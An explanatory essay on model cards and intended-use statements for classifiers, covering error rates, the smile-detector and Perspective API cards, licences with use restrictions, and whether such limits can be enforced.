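# Intended-use and out-of-scope statements for classifiers: what they say, what happens when they are ignored, and who enforces them

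## What an intended-use statement is, and what errors a classifier makes

An intended-use statement is a developer's written account of what a model is for and who should use it. It usually comes with a list of out-of-scope uses, which are uses the developer considers unsuitable for the model. Many of the models with such statements are classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photo or a text, to one of a set of categories. A spam filter is a classifier with two categories, and so is a program that takes a photo of a face and outputs "smiling" or "not smiling".

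The developer builds and releases the classifier, and the deployer uses it on real cases. They may be the same company, but often they have never spoken, as when a research group posts a model online and an app maker downloads it. The developer knows what data the model was trained on and how it did in tests, while the deployer knows whose faces it will classify and what happens to someone when the answer is wrong. An intended-use statement is one way for the developer to pass some of its knowledge to the deployer.

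### From a score to a yes or no

Most classifiers produce a score, typically between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely it is that the input belongs to the category. Someone picks a decision threshold, and every input that scores above it counts as a yes. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for programmers, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, both emails go to the spam folder, but with the same model and a threshold of 0.95, only the first one does.

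Raising the threshold means fewer items are labeled positive, so false alarms become rarer and misses more common. Lowering it does the reverse. A threshold of 0.5 is often not the neutral choice it appears to be. Google warns against it when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, or when one category is rare, such as when only 0.01% of emails are spam.

Commercial smile detectors have the same two-part output. AWS's *Smile*, a reference page for Amazon's cloud-based face-analysis service, describes a true-or-false value for whether the face is smiling and a confidence from 0 to 100. A deployer can use the value as given, or accept a "smiling" only when its confidence is at least, say, 90, which in effect sets a stricter threshold than Amazon's.

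### The smile detector's card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a model card, a one- or two-page document that gives the model's intended use, test results and limits. They argued that existing documentation, where developers supplied any, gave prospective users very little information, so biases were discovered only after they had harmed people. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019.

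The intended-use part of the card has entries for the main uses, the main users and the out-of-scope uses. Developers may define the uses as broadly or as narrowly as they like, so a plant recogniser might be meant for the whole world or only for the Pacific Northwest. Mitchell and colleagues took inspiration for the out-of-scope entry from warning labels on food and toys. They asked developers to think of technology that people might confuse with theirs, and of similar settings where people might try the model. One of their sample entries is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or a piece of one.

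To show the format at work, they filled in a card for a smile detector that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto had developed in 2018. The detector is a convolutional neural network, a standard design for images. Its developers first trained it to recognise faces and then adjusted it to sort photos into smiling and not smiling. Under "Intended Use" the card has three points:

- The detector is for fun applications, such as putting cartoon smiles on real images; for augmentative ones, such as providing details for people who are blind; and for assisting ones, such as finding the smiling photos in a collection.
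- It is "particularly intended for younger audiences".
- It is "not suitable for emotion detection or determining affect", since the annotators had labelled how faces looked and not what people felt.

The emotion exclusion follows from the training data. The detector was trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the collection holds 202,599 images of 10,177 people, each with 40 true-or-false labels such as "bald", "wearing hat" and "smiling". CelebA's makers disclosed only that "a professional labeling company" did the labelling. The labellers had only the pictures, so they would label a grinning actor as smiling even if he was miserable, and would not label a happy actor as smiling if his face didn't show it. Even if a model reproduced those labels perfectly, nobody would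 know how often the people it classified as smiling were happy, because nobody recorded happiness. The test photos come from the same collection, so the test results can't settle this either, and a bigger network or more celebrity photos wouldn't help.

The line about younger audiences is harder to interpret. The card has no explanation for it and no definition of "audiences", which could mean the people who use the app or the people in the photos. The line is probably there because the detector did badly on older men in the tests. In the body of the paper, the researchers add that it may be unwise to use the detector on a diverse audience, but they left that caution off the card, so a deployer who read only the card would miss it. The card does include a note that the data lacks labels for race and skin type, although earlier research had linked skin type to uneven errors.

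The same paper has a second card, for a classifier that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, developed it to support human moderators and to give feedback to people writing comments. The card rules out fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals. Unlike the smile detector's limits, these concern what people do with the output. A comment gets the same score whether or not a moderator looks at it, so a deployer could not learn about these limits from any accuracy figure.

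Model cards have since become the main form of documentation on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models of every kind. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models there had a card. Many cards are short, with a median length of about 238 words and a minimum of 11 characters. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60% of a sample of 100 cards reported out-of-scope uses. A keyword check in *Learning From the Best* (2026) found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 cards for popular models.

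Multiplying 67% by 60% gives an estimate that about four in ten models on the site have an out-of-scope statement. This is probably too high, because the *AI Transparency Atlas* sample likely leans towards better-documented models. More than 90% of its cards covered the computing power the model needs, which would be unlikely if they were like the typical card, which is 238 words long.

### Four ways to count mistakes

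A yes-or-no classifier can make two kinds of error. It can output "smiling" for a face that isn't smiling (a false positive, or false alarm), or "not smiling" for a face that is (a false negative, or miss). Four error rates are in common use because people divide the count of each kind of error by either of two totals.

An invented test has 1,000 photos, 500 of which show a smile. The detector finds 450 of the smiles and misses 50. It also raises 50 false alarms among the 500 photos without a smile.

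| | Face is smiling | Face is not smiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector outputs yes | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Detector outputs no | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Programmers call this table a confusion matrix. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) gives the standard definitions of the four rates, each of which is calculated within a single column or row.

| Error rate | What it measures | In the example |
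|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of true noes wrongly called yes | 50 / (50 + 450) = 10% |
| False negative rate | Share of true yeses wrongly called no | 50 / (450 + 50) = 10% |
| False discovery rate | Share of yes answers that are wrong | 50 / (450 + 50) = 10% |
| False omission rate | Share of no answers that are wrong | 50 / (50 + 450) = 10% |

All four rates are 10% only because the base rate (the share of cases where the true answer is yes) is exactly one half and there are as many misses as false alarms. If either condition changes, the rates are no longer all equal. Suppose the deployer raises the threshold, so that false alarms drop from 50 to 20 while misses rise from 50 to 100. The false positive rate is now 4% and the false negative rate 20%. The detector outputs yes for 420 photos, 20 of them wrongly, so the false discovery rate is just under 5%. It outputs no for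 580 photos, 100 of them wrongly, so the false omission rate is about 17%.

Which of these error rates matters depends on the person's situation. Someone who smiled and wants to be in the album cares about the false negative rate, the share of real smiles the detector missed. Someone looking through the finished album sees only the photos the detector labeled as smiles, so they care about the false discovery rate.

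The smile detector's card garbles the definitions of the false discovery and false omission rates. It describes them as the fractions of negative and positive *predictions* that the model incorrectly predicts to be positive and negative, but a prediction of "not smiling" can't also be a prediction of "smiling". Replacing "predictions" with "faces" makes the sentence make sense, but it then defines the false positive and false negative rates, which the card lists separately. Verma and Rubin, whom the card cites at this point, define the false discovery and false omission rates correctly.

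The real detector did about as well as the invented one. At a threshold of 0.5, Mitchell and colleagues report all four error rates between 4% and 14%, so the rates could differ considerably by age and sex. For 500 smiling faces, a false negative rate of 4% would mean 20 missed smiles, and 14% would mean 70. The even split in the table is also close to the real data. Of 10,136 CelebA faces that Wu and colleagues examined for consistency, 5,064 were labeled "smiling".

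Strictly, those percentages measure disagreement with CelebA's labels, which are unreliable. Wu and colleagues had two people label the same 1,000 photos independently, and the two disagreed about "smiling" on 141 of them, or 14%, which is as high as the top of the detector's error range. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs in CelebA where the same face image appears twice, and in 196 of those pairs one copy is labelled "smiling" and the other isn't. Presumably, then, some of the detector's recorded errors are photos that a sensible person would label as the detector did, and some of its recorded successes match a labeller's mistake. Smiling is fairly easy to see in a photo. On whether a face has high cheekbones, the two people agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

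### Where developers write the limits down

Deployers may also find limits on use outside model cards, since a developer may use several kinds of document for the same product.

- Model cards describe a model and its limits. On the card for Google's *Face Detection*, the company explains that the model locates faces without identifying anyone, and that it is "not designed for estimating the size of a crowd".
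- Acceptable use policies are developers' lists of forbidden uses, which may or may not be part of a binding contract. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, bar customers from inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Licences set the terms on which somebody may use or pass on a model. BigScience, the research initiative behind the language model BLOOM, wrote one that is "informed by the model card associated with the model". McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, looked at almost 650,000 models with licences on Hugging Face and found restrictions on behaviour in 12.1% of cases, against 61.5% with ordinary open-source terms.
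- Product instructions tell programmers how to read an output. AWS's *Emotion* page lists "HAPPY", "SAD" and "ANGRY" among the possible results, then warns that none of them is a determination of the person's internal emotional state and that customers should not use them as one.
- Medical device labels name the patients a device is for, and often the ones it is not for. Apple excludes people under 22, and anyone with an earlier diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, from the Apple Watch feature that looks for signs of that condition in the pulse. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* for LumineticsCore, which detects eye disease in people with diabetes, go as far as naming the camera, and exclude patients who are pregnant or who already report blurred vision.

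Medical device labelling may soon include model cards. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a non-binding draft guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, has a sample model card in an appendix. According to a law firm's summary, King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the agency recommends that manufacturers put such a card in the device's labelling and wants the labelling to cover "all known limitations".

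## The view that a clear statement helps deployers choose well

The case for writing down a classifier's limits assumes that misuse often comes from ignorance. On this view, deployers who pick the wrong classifier usually mean no harm and would have picked another if they had known what the developer knew. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face and then helped show that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. The companies could have compared error rates across groups before selling the systems, and customers who saw the results could have bought something else.

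A statement also takes little effort, since the developer writes a page or two once and every later deployer can read it in minutes. If developers all use the same headings, a deployer can compare the model cards of three smile detectors and pick the one whose test conditions are closest to its own. Electronics makers already do this with datasheets that show how each component performs under various test conditions. Mitchell and colleagues thought developers would have a motive to publish cards, because a card helps customers see which model best suits their purpose.

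"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says developers should publish a card only after a careful review finds that the model's foreseeable benefits outweigh its foreseeable risks. It does not offer the card as an excuse for a risky release.

### What the template asks for

Besides the intended uses, developers filling in the template state whom they built the model for, such as hobbyists or businesses. Mitchell and colleagues included this field to help readers judge how robust the model might be, since someone who built a model for hobbyists probably didn't test it on all the unusual inputs a large company receives. Developers can also recommend a better alternative under out-of-scope uses. In one sample entry, they limit a classifier to black-and-white images and refer anyone with colour images to their group's colour classifier.

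Warning labels inspired the out-of-scope entry, and they illustrate the argument well. A biscuit maker knows its biscuits contain nuts, the shopper knows who at home is allergic, and a few words on the packet let the shopper use both facts. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a biscuit maker can list allergens from its known ingredients, while a classifier's developer has to guess what strangers will try to do with it.

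Google kept the idea of comparison in its later outline of a model card, where the entry on intended usage is meant partly to show "the benefits of using this model relative to others". The outline also has an entry for known limitations, but none for out-of-scope uses, the part of the earlier template closest to a warning label.

### Limits on inputs and limits on uses

A deployer can check an input limit such as "Not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" with a line of code. Before adopting the model, they can count how many of their texts are too short, and afterwards they can have the program skip such texts. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) singled out for praise a card of this kind for Nvidia's PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images. The card lists problems with objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels,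 objects more than 20% hidden, and photos taken in the dark.

The statement "Not intended to make judgments about specific individuals" limits how a classifier should be used. An input filter can't enforce this limit, because a comment doesn't show whether someone will use its score to ban the person who wrote it. Deployers know their plans and can compare them with the statement, but the wording can be wide open to interpretation, and they have no measurement to settle a doubtful case.

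### The toxicity classifier's card

That limit comes from the second card in the model cards paper, for the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. The card defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make you leave the discussion. Jigsaw trained the classifier on comments that crowdworkers had labelled toxic or not, taken from forums such as Wikipedia's and the New York Times's. The intended-use section rules out only judgments about individuals and fully automated moderation. It leaves the permitted uses open, describing them as "a wide range of use cases such as supporting human moderation".

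The card reports that the first version of the classifier did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that the fifth did better. A deployer would want to know this. But the card's only measure is how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments across all thresholds. A moderator who wants to hide everything scoring above 0.9 can't learn from it how many harmless comments would be hidden.

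The card also contains no reason for either limit. Conversation AI, the research effort behind the service, gave one elsewhere, advising against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". Including that reason on the card would have been useful, because a deployer who knows it can ask whether it still holds for a newer version. The limit on judging individuals may be related to privacy. Jigsaw kept users' histories out of the classifier to protect their privacy, so a score describes a single comment rather than the person who wrote it.

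Some deployers used the service much as the card suggests. A plugin for the forum software Discourse warns people who are about to submit a toxic post and alerts the moderators if they post it anyway. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that the New York Times ran its own test of how the service scored phrases about identity and told its human moderators about the results. With the service's help, the Times tripled the number of articles open to comments, according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*. On this view, the Times used an imperfect classifier as a deployer should. It knew about the errors, kept people in charge and still got something valuable from the classifier.

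It is harder to tell whether FACEIT, a European gaming platform, stayed within Jigsaw's limits. The platform used the toxicity score to give players warnings or bans, which they could appeal to a human moderator. A ban that a human reviews only if the player appeals seems close to fully automated moderation, and it is certainly a judgment about a specific person. Yet Jigsaw presented FACEIT as a success in a press release, citing a 20% drop in toxic messages. Either Jigsaw thought the appeal was enough to satisfy its limits or it no longer cared much about them. A deployer who read both the limits and the press release would have had trouble knowing which.

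### What became of the service

Jigsaw says Perspective API has over 1,000 partners and is used almost two billion times a day, in 18 languages. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to a replacement.

By then the service was being used well beyond comment sections. Lucy Vasserman, who leads engineering at Jigsaw and co-wrote the model cards paper, described one new use in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used the service to help check their language models' output and to remove harmful text from training data.

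Researchers had adopted it too. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the service. In 140 of them it served as a measuring instrument: 50 measured online discussion, 61 evaluated language models and 29 filtered training data. Some of these researchers took the toxicity score as a measure of hate speech or political incivility without mentioning that these are different things. The difference matters. A comment can be rude without attacking anyone's religion or race, and a politely worded one can be hateful. On tweets from members of the US Congress, the service's scores matched human judgments of incivility so badly that no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.)

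Hartmann and colleagues describe Jigsaw as unusually open for a commercial provider, with model cards, advice on thresholds and published tests of its own biases. People still used the service for things it could not do well, which seems to count against the idea that documentation leads to good choices.

Still, the card in the 2019 paper was not very clear about any of this. Under the template, a card should list technology that people might easily confuse with the model. Hate speech detection is the obvious candidate for a toxicity classifier, but the card doesn't mention it. The card's phrase "a wide range of use cases such as" doesn't exclude much either. One of the ten requirements Hartmann and colleagues set for a successor is that it state what the tool measures, under what conditions, and where that stops applying. This is a request for a better intended-use statement, which suggests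 that they still see value in such statements.

Their other complaints concern facts that deployers could not have got from Jigsaw's documents:

- The service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and the published documentation omitted this. It is an input limit that anyone could have checked in seconds, had they known about it.
- The labellers' instructions did not match the public definition. Under the definition a toxic comment is rude and also likely to drive people away, but labellers could mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone.
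- Jigsaw retrained the classifier without version numbers or a log of changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

Mitchell and colleagues anticipated the last problem, and used this classifier to show why a model card needs an update with every release. Jigsaw's failures are well known partly because it published so much. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective API was worse than closed competitors that nobody can inspect.

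### Whether developers can write good statements

A clear statement can help deployers only if developers write one. Bhat and colleagues checked 132 documents in 2022, most of them model cards from Hugging Face, GitHub and company websites, against 22 yes-or-no questions. More than half of the documents explained what the model was for, but only 32% described situations in which not to use it. On Hugging Face, the most popular models were no better documented than the less popular ones. The 32% figure is old, and 30 of the documents were not presented as model cards. The scoring was also lenient, since a vague sentence counted as much as a precise one.

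The researchers then built a tool called DocML to encourage better habits. It displays the sections of a model card beside the notebook where a data scientist writes code, with a short description of each section and links to good examples. If someone tries to export a card with empty sections, the tool points them out.

Sixteen people who had shared at least one model before took part in a test of DocML, and eight of them were given the tool. Both groups had just heard about model cards. Each participant received an incomplete card for an existing project, with three mistakes planted in it. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the documentation, then about 20 more to build a new model and update the documentation.

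Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and nobody in the other group did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, all three would be in the DocML group about one time in ten by chance. The tool had no visible effect on accuracy. The group with it fixed nine of its 24 planted mistakes, and the group without it fixed ten. Bhat and colleagues doubted that a lab study could show much about nudging, because they had just reminded everyone of what a card should contain.

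*Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people who had documented generative models on open platforms. One had previously worked on a classifier that detects empathy in text. He said that "the use of the model can be determined properly" for that classifier, but that a language model has too many possible uses to list and that predicting misuse was "a speculative guess". His comparison suggests that intended uses are easier to specify for classifiers than for language models. However, Perspective API had a single narrow task, and people still found uses for it that its card didn't mention.

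Knowing the limits was only part of the difficulty. Another developer asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses, a fair objection to the hope that developers will publish limits to attract customers. A third had written at length about ethical considerations but never received feedback on his section about bias and limitations. One team pasted the same disclaimer into every card to avoid liability.

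Tang and colleagues did find good statements. One card excluded using the model to assess people for jobs, education or credit, which is specific enough for a deployer to act on. But the interviewees had volunteered for a study about documentation, so they probably care about it more than most developers do.

If developers find the job tedious, perhaps a language model could do it for them. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tried this with 48 Hugging Face models, chosen because they were popular and had cards of at least 1,000 words. Even so, 19 of the 48 cards had nothing on out-of-scope uses. The other 60% had something, about the same share as in the *AI Transparency Atlas* sample.

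In the first experiment, a language model was told to sort the text of each existing card into the standard template without adding anything. It mostly followed the instructions, but in 15 of the 48 cards it invented content about the primary intended users. Typically it wrote a list like "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" where the developer had named few or none of these groups. It added made-up or misread material to the out-of-scope section only once.

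In the second experiment, a language model drafted new cards from the project's files and any associated research papers, without seeing the original card. A jury of language models found no factual errors in 26 of the 48 drafts, and between one and three faulty sections in each of the others. The test was generous, because one of the jurors, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written the drafts, and a section counted as wrong only if two jurors agreed. The out-of-scope section was empty in 16 drafts, only slightly fewer than the 19 human-written cards that left it empty.

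Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes when copying facts from files. They would still have trouble with intended use, because developers often don't record in those files who they had in mind or which uses worried them. An automatic draft can save the developer some typing, but someone who knows this information has to supply it and be willing to publish the unflattering parts.

When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They thought it unlikely that any standard would soon be strict enough to prevent cards from misleading readers, intentionally or not, so they also wanted outsiders to audit models.

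## The view that a statement without force is only a disclaimer

A deployer can read and understand an accurate model card and still ignore it. Sceptics argue that an intended-use statement mainly protects the developer unless somebody can make the deployer comply.

The developer of a smile detector can easily add "not suitable for emotion detection" to its model card. The warning doesn't change the model, so a company can still use it to score its waiters' moods, and the developer keeps the customer. If the scores then hurt someone, the developer can point to the card and blame the company. Because the developer benefits from the warning whether or not anybody heeds it, the warning is poor evidence that the developer tried to prevent the use. Consistent with this argument, one team that Tang and colleagues interviewed pasted the same disclaimer into every card to avoid liability.

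Amazon's face-analysis service also fits the argument. It gives faces labels such as "ANGRY", and Amazon warns customers not to take these as real feelings. The AWS page with that warning also forbids uses that violate the EU's AI Act or any other applicable law, which customers had to obey anyway. The labels do have harmless uses, such as finding stock photos of people who look angry. Still, Amazon runs the service and could remove the labels, but it chose to add a warning instead.

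Amazon has also used its documentation to answer researchers who criticised the quality of its face analysis. In a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *commentary thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on amazon rekognition*, the company pointed out that its documentation tells police to use face recognition results only at a confidence of 99% or more, and only as one piece of evidence among many. The advice is sensible, but it makes a false match at 95% look like the police's fault, although Amazon only recommends the threshold.

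Language models, like classifiers, can be used in ways their developers rule out. The law article *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reports that models still answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice when their developers' terms prohibited such uses.

### What 500 popular models come with

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. A foundation model is a general model that others adapt to many tasks, and "open-weight" means that anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The sample is therefore mostly general models such as language models, and the findings apply to classifiers only by analogy. The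 analogy is good for the legal questions, since a licence works in much the same way whatever the model outputs. It is weaker for the contents of the cards, because some risks of language models, such as giving instructions for making weapons, don't arise for a classifier such as a smile detector.

| What the model comes with | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
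| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Nearly all of these models have a card, compared with 67% of models across the whole site. Only about one in five has a list of forbidden uses.

The 75.2% is probably too generous. It seems to rest on the researchers' keyword search for safety content in the cards. Their keywords for information security include "capabilities", and their keywords for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers in effect include it too. A card that mentions a model's "multilingual capabilities" would therefore count as covering both, and these are the two most common safety topics in the results, at 288 and 256 cards.

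The 21.2%, however, depends on a strict rule that a policy counts only if the model card mentions it. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, but Chae and colleagues left it out because the cards don't mention it. Counting it would raise the share to about 40%. Leaving it out seems right if the question is what a person downloading the model would see.

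Chae and colleagues also tested whether more popular models had deeper documentation, measured by the number of governance-related keywords in the model card. They found no meaningful relation, with downloads accounting for less than 1% of the variation. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of these keywords, while Qwen's contained few.

This result counts against the hope that developers will document their models well to win customers. If customers rewarded thorough cards, the most downloaded models should tend to have them. But the test can't reveal a difference between popular and obscure models, because all 500 are very popular. It also relies on keywords, and long boilerplate can contain more of them than a short, precise warning.

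### Why the limits may bind nobody

Suppose a research group releases a smile detector under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that 223 of the 500 models use. Its card excludes emotion inference and links to an acceptable use policy that forbids it. A company downloads the detector and sells restaurants an app that grades waiters' moods. Can the group do anything about it?

The first obstacle is the licence. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work for any purpose. This is deliberate, because the Open Source Initiative, which approves such licences, doesn't allow them to exclude any field of activity. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence is incompatible with limits on use and will often override a separate policy. The company can reply that the licence allowed it to build the app. About 61% of the models in the study have permissive licences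 of this kind.

For the group to enforce the linked policy as a separate contract, users would need to have agreed to it. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless the user knew about them or the site made them hard to miss. Henderson and Lemley describe this as a low bar, which a conspicuous link or an "I agree" button usually clears. Meta already requires people to accept terms before they download its Llama models from the official source, and the research group could fix this weakness fairly easily by doing the same.

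It is harder to bind people to a model's terms when they got the model from someone other than its developer. Henderson and Lemley report that users regularly upload copies of models with the terms changed or missing. Someone who downloads such a copy has not agreed to the original terms.

Ordinary software licences avoid this problem by relying on copyright. Copying a protected program without permission is infringement, even if the copier never agreed to a contract. But Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone owns a copyright in model weights. US copyright requires a human author, and an automated training process produces the weights. Weights may also be purely functional, like a procedure, which copyright doesn't protect. Two years later, Chae and colleagues still found no settled precedent on the question.

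Even a valid copyright might not help much. US courts distinguish conditions on the permission to copy from a licence's other promises, called covenants. Breaking a condition can infringe copyright, but breaking a covenant is at most a breach of contract, which again requires a contract. A ban on emotion inference has little to do with copying, so a court could easily treat it as a covenant.

Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that try to recreate copyright where none exists. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website of fan-transcribed song lyrics, that Google had broken the site's terms by copying the transcriptions. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics. These cases probably threaten terms that forbid copying or competition more than they threaten a ban on emotion inference. Henderson and Lemley themselves accept that some narrow terms on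 responsible use may be enforceable.

The group would also have to find out about the app. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can monitor accounts and close them, but a downloaded model runs on the deployer's machines, where its developer can't see how it is used. Existing tools offer little help, according to the 2025 paper by McDuff and colleagues, who favour licences with use restrictions. Software that scans code can detect that a program contains a certain model, but it is much worse at detecting what the program is for. McDuff and colleagues suggest watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output that identify its source. These might work for generated text or images, but a smile detector's "yes" is too short to contain one.

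The wording of these statements can also cause trouble. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, point out that "use case" is ambiguous. When a model translates messages on a social network, the use could be "social media", "translation" or predicting the next word. Likewise, a photo app that collects "happy memories" by searching for smiles is both finding smiling photos, which the smile detector's card allows, and labelling people as happy, which the card arguably rules out. A developer who went to court over the app could not be confident of winning.

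### Licences that carry the limits along

One response is to write the limits into the licence. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed licences with "legally enforceable" conditions on how people use a model. These became known as Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs.

Their main advance over a linked policy is a clause that passes the restrictions on to later users. CompVis (2022), the research group whose name is on the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, included one. If the smile detector had such a licence with a ban on emotion inference, the clause would work as follows:

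1. The research group releases the detector, and permission to use and share it depends on accepting the ban.
2. A company retrains the detector on its own photos. Before supplying the new version to a restaurant chain, it must put the ban into their agreement as "an enforceable provision".
3. The company must also tell the chain about the ban, if the licence follows BigCode's *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License*.
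4. If the chain passes the detector on, it must do the same for the next user.

Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* otherwise lets the company choose its own terms. The chain has now agreed to the ban, which partly solves the problem of users who never agreed to anything. But its agreement is with the company, which profits from the sale and has little reason to enforce the ban. The research group may still have no contract with the chain, in which case its claim would depend on a copyright that is itself doubtful.

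RAIL clauses can suit classifiers well. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) gives the example of a model that identifies bacterial diseases, with a term against relying on it alone for a diagnosis. This is close to Jigsaw's advice against fully automated moderation. But most developers use a standard form. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 kinds of restriction. Some clearly concern classifiers, such as bans on predicting that a person will commit a crime. None mentions emotion inference, though a ban on inferring extra personal information without consent might cover it. To be sure it was covered, the smile detector's developers would have had to write their own clause, but one developer in the study described licensing as "not our expertise".

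RAILs spread quickly, helped by Stable Diffusion. Their share of licensed models on Hugging Face rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024. By May 2025, licences with use restrictions had about half that share. Some developers have moved away from them. The Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues took such switches as a sign that developers are unsure about clauses that no court has tested.

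Restrictions also tend to be lost when models are reused. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that when models are built from other models, licences generally drift from restrictive types, including RAILs, towards permissive ones. The loss seems to be greatest when programmers build a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of popular Hugging Face models with those of programs that run them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In 35.5% of 362,424 pairings, the program's licence conflicted with the model's, usually because it had dropped the model's restrictions. Of the programs using models with AI-specific licences such as RAILs, only 0.4% kept those terms.

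These violations concern missing licence terms rather than forbidden uses. A program that just sorted holiday photos still counted if its licence lacked the required terms. It is also debatable whether a program that only fetches a model from Hugging Face when it runs has to repeat the model's licence. The rate depends heavily on such choices, and is 3.2% under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't account for AI-specific terms. Even so, the pass-on clause works only if the next person sees the restriction, and someone who picks up one of these programs will usually see a permissive licence and no restriction. Most of the failures look like carelessness, since Jewitt and colleagues found that a different choice of licence would have fixed 86.4% of them.

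### Whether anyone has enforced a clause

In late 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms on responsible use. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids harassing others, yet no developer had sued the people who used the model to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley suspect that the weakness of the legal case is a better explanation than the cost of suing, since some of the companies involved are among the largest in the world.

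The nearest thing to enforcement came from a platform, Hugging Face. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how it removed models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. Staff publicly cited a section of the underlying project's licence, and the site later said that the rightsholder had made a request. So a licence can at least give a platform grounds to remove a model. The case is a strange precedent for responsible AI, however, and removing a page doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

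The drafters may never have expected many lawsuits. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a blog post on the standard RAIL text, questions how far the point was "expressing ethical concern as opposed to really going after unethical uses". A licence could still discourage cautious companies, whose lawyers read the terms before anyone uses the model. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but it wouldn't appear in court records, so the lack of lawsuits doesn't prove that the clauses are useless.

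### A warning as evidence

Chae and colleagues would keep model cards. They propose a revised Apache licence that attaches the acceptable use policy and replaces the copyright notice with a model card. This would remove the conflict between licence and policy, though it wouldn't create a copyright in the weights. They also suggest measures that don't need a court, such as making people acknowledge a model's limits before downloading it and having platforms remove models with a record of misuse.

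They also want documentation to put deployers "on notice", which may be the best reply to the objection that a warning without force is worthless. Suppose a restaurant fires a waiter because the app graded him as miserable, and he sues the restaurant. His claim wouldn't depend on a contract with the detector's developer. If the restaurant argued that nobody could have known the scores were meaningless, he could point to a public card saying the detector is not suitable for detecting emotion. The card would help him most if the restaurant had read it, and much less if the app maker had never passed it on.

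The same card could be awkward for the developer, because it proves that the developer foresaw the misuse. A company that warns against reading emotions from faces while selling a service that labels faces "ANGRY" runs this risk. Cautious developers therefore have a reason to keep their warnings vague, which makes the warnings less useful to the waiter and to honest deployers.

Henderson and Lemley are ambivalent about stronger terms. Unenforceable terms leave developers with fewer ways to stop harmful uses. But companies also write terms to keep out competitors, and some have used them to intimidate researchers who look for flaws in their models. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid.

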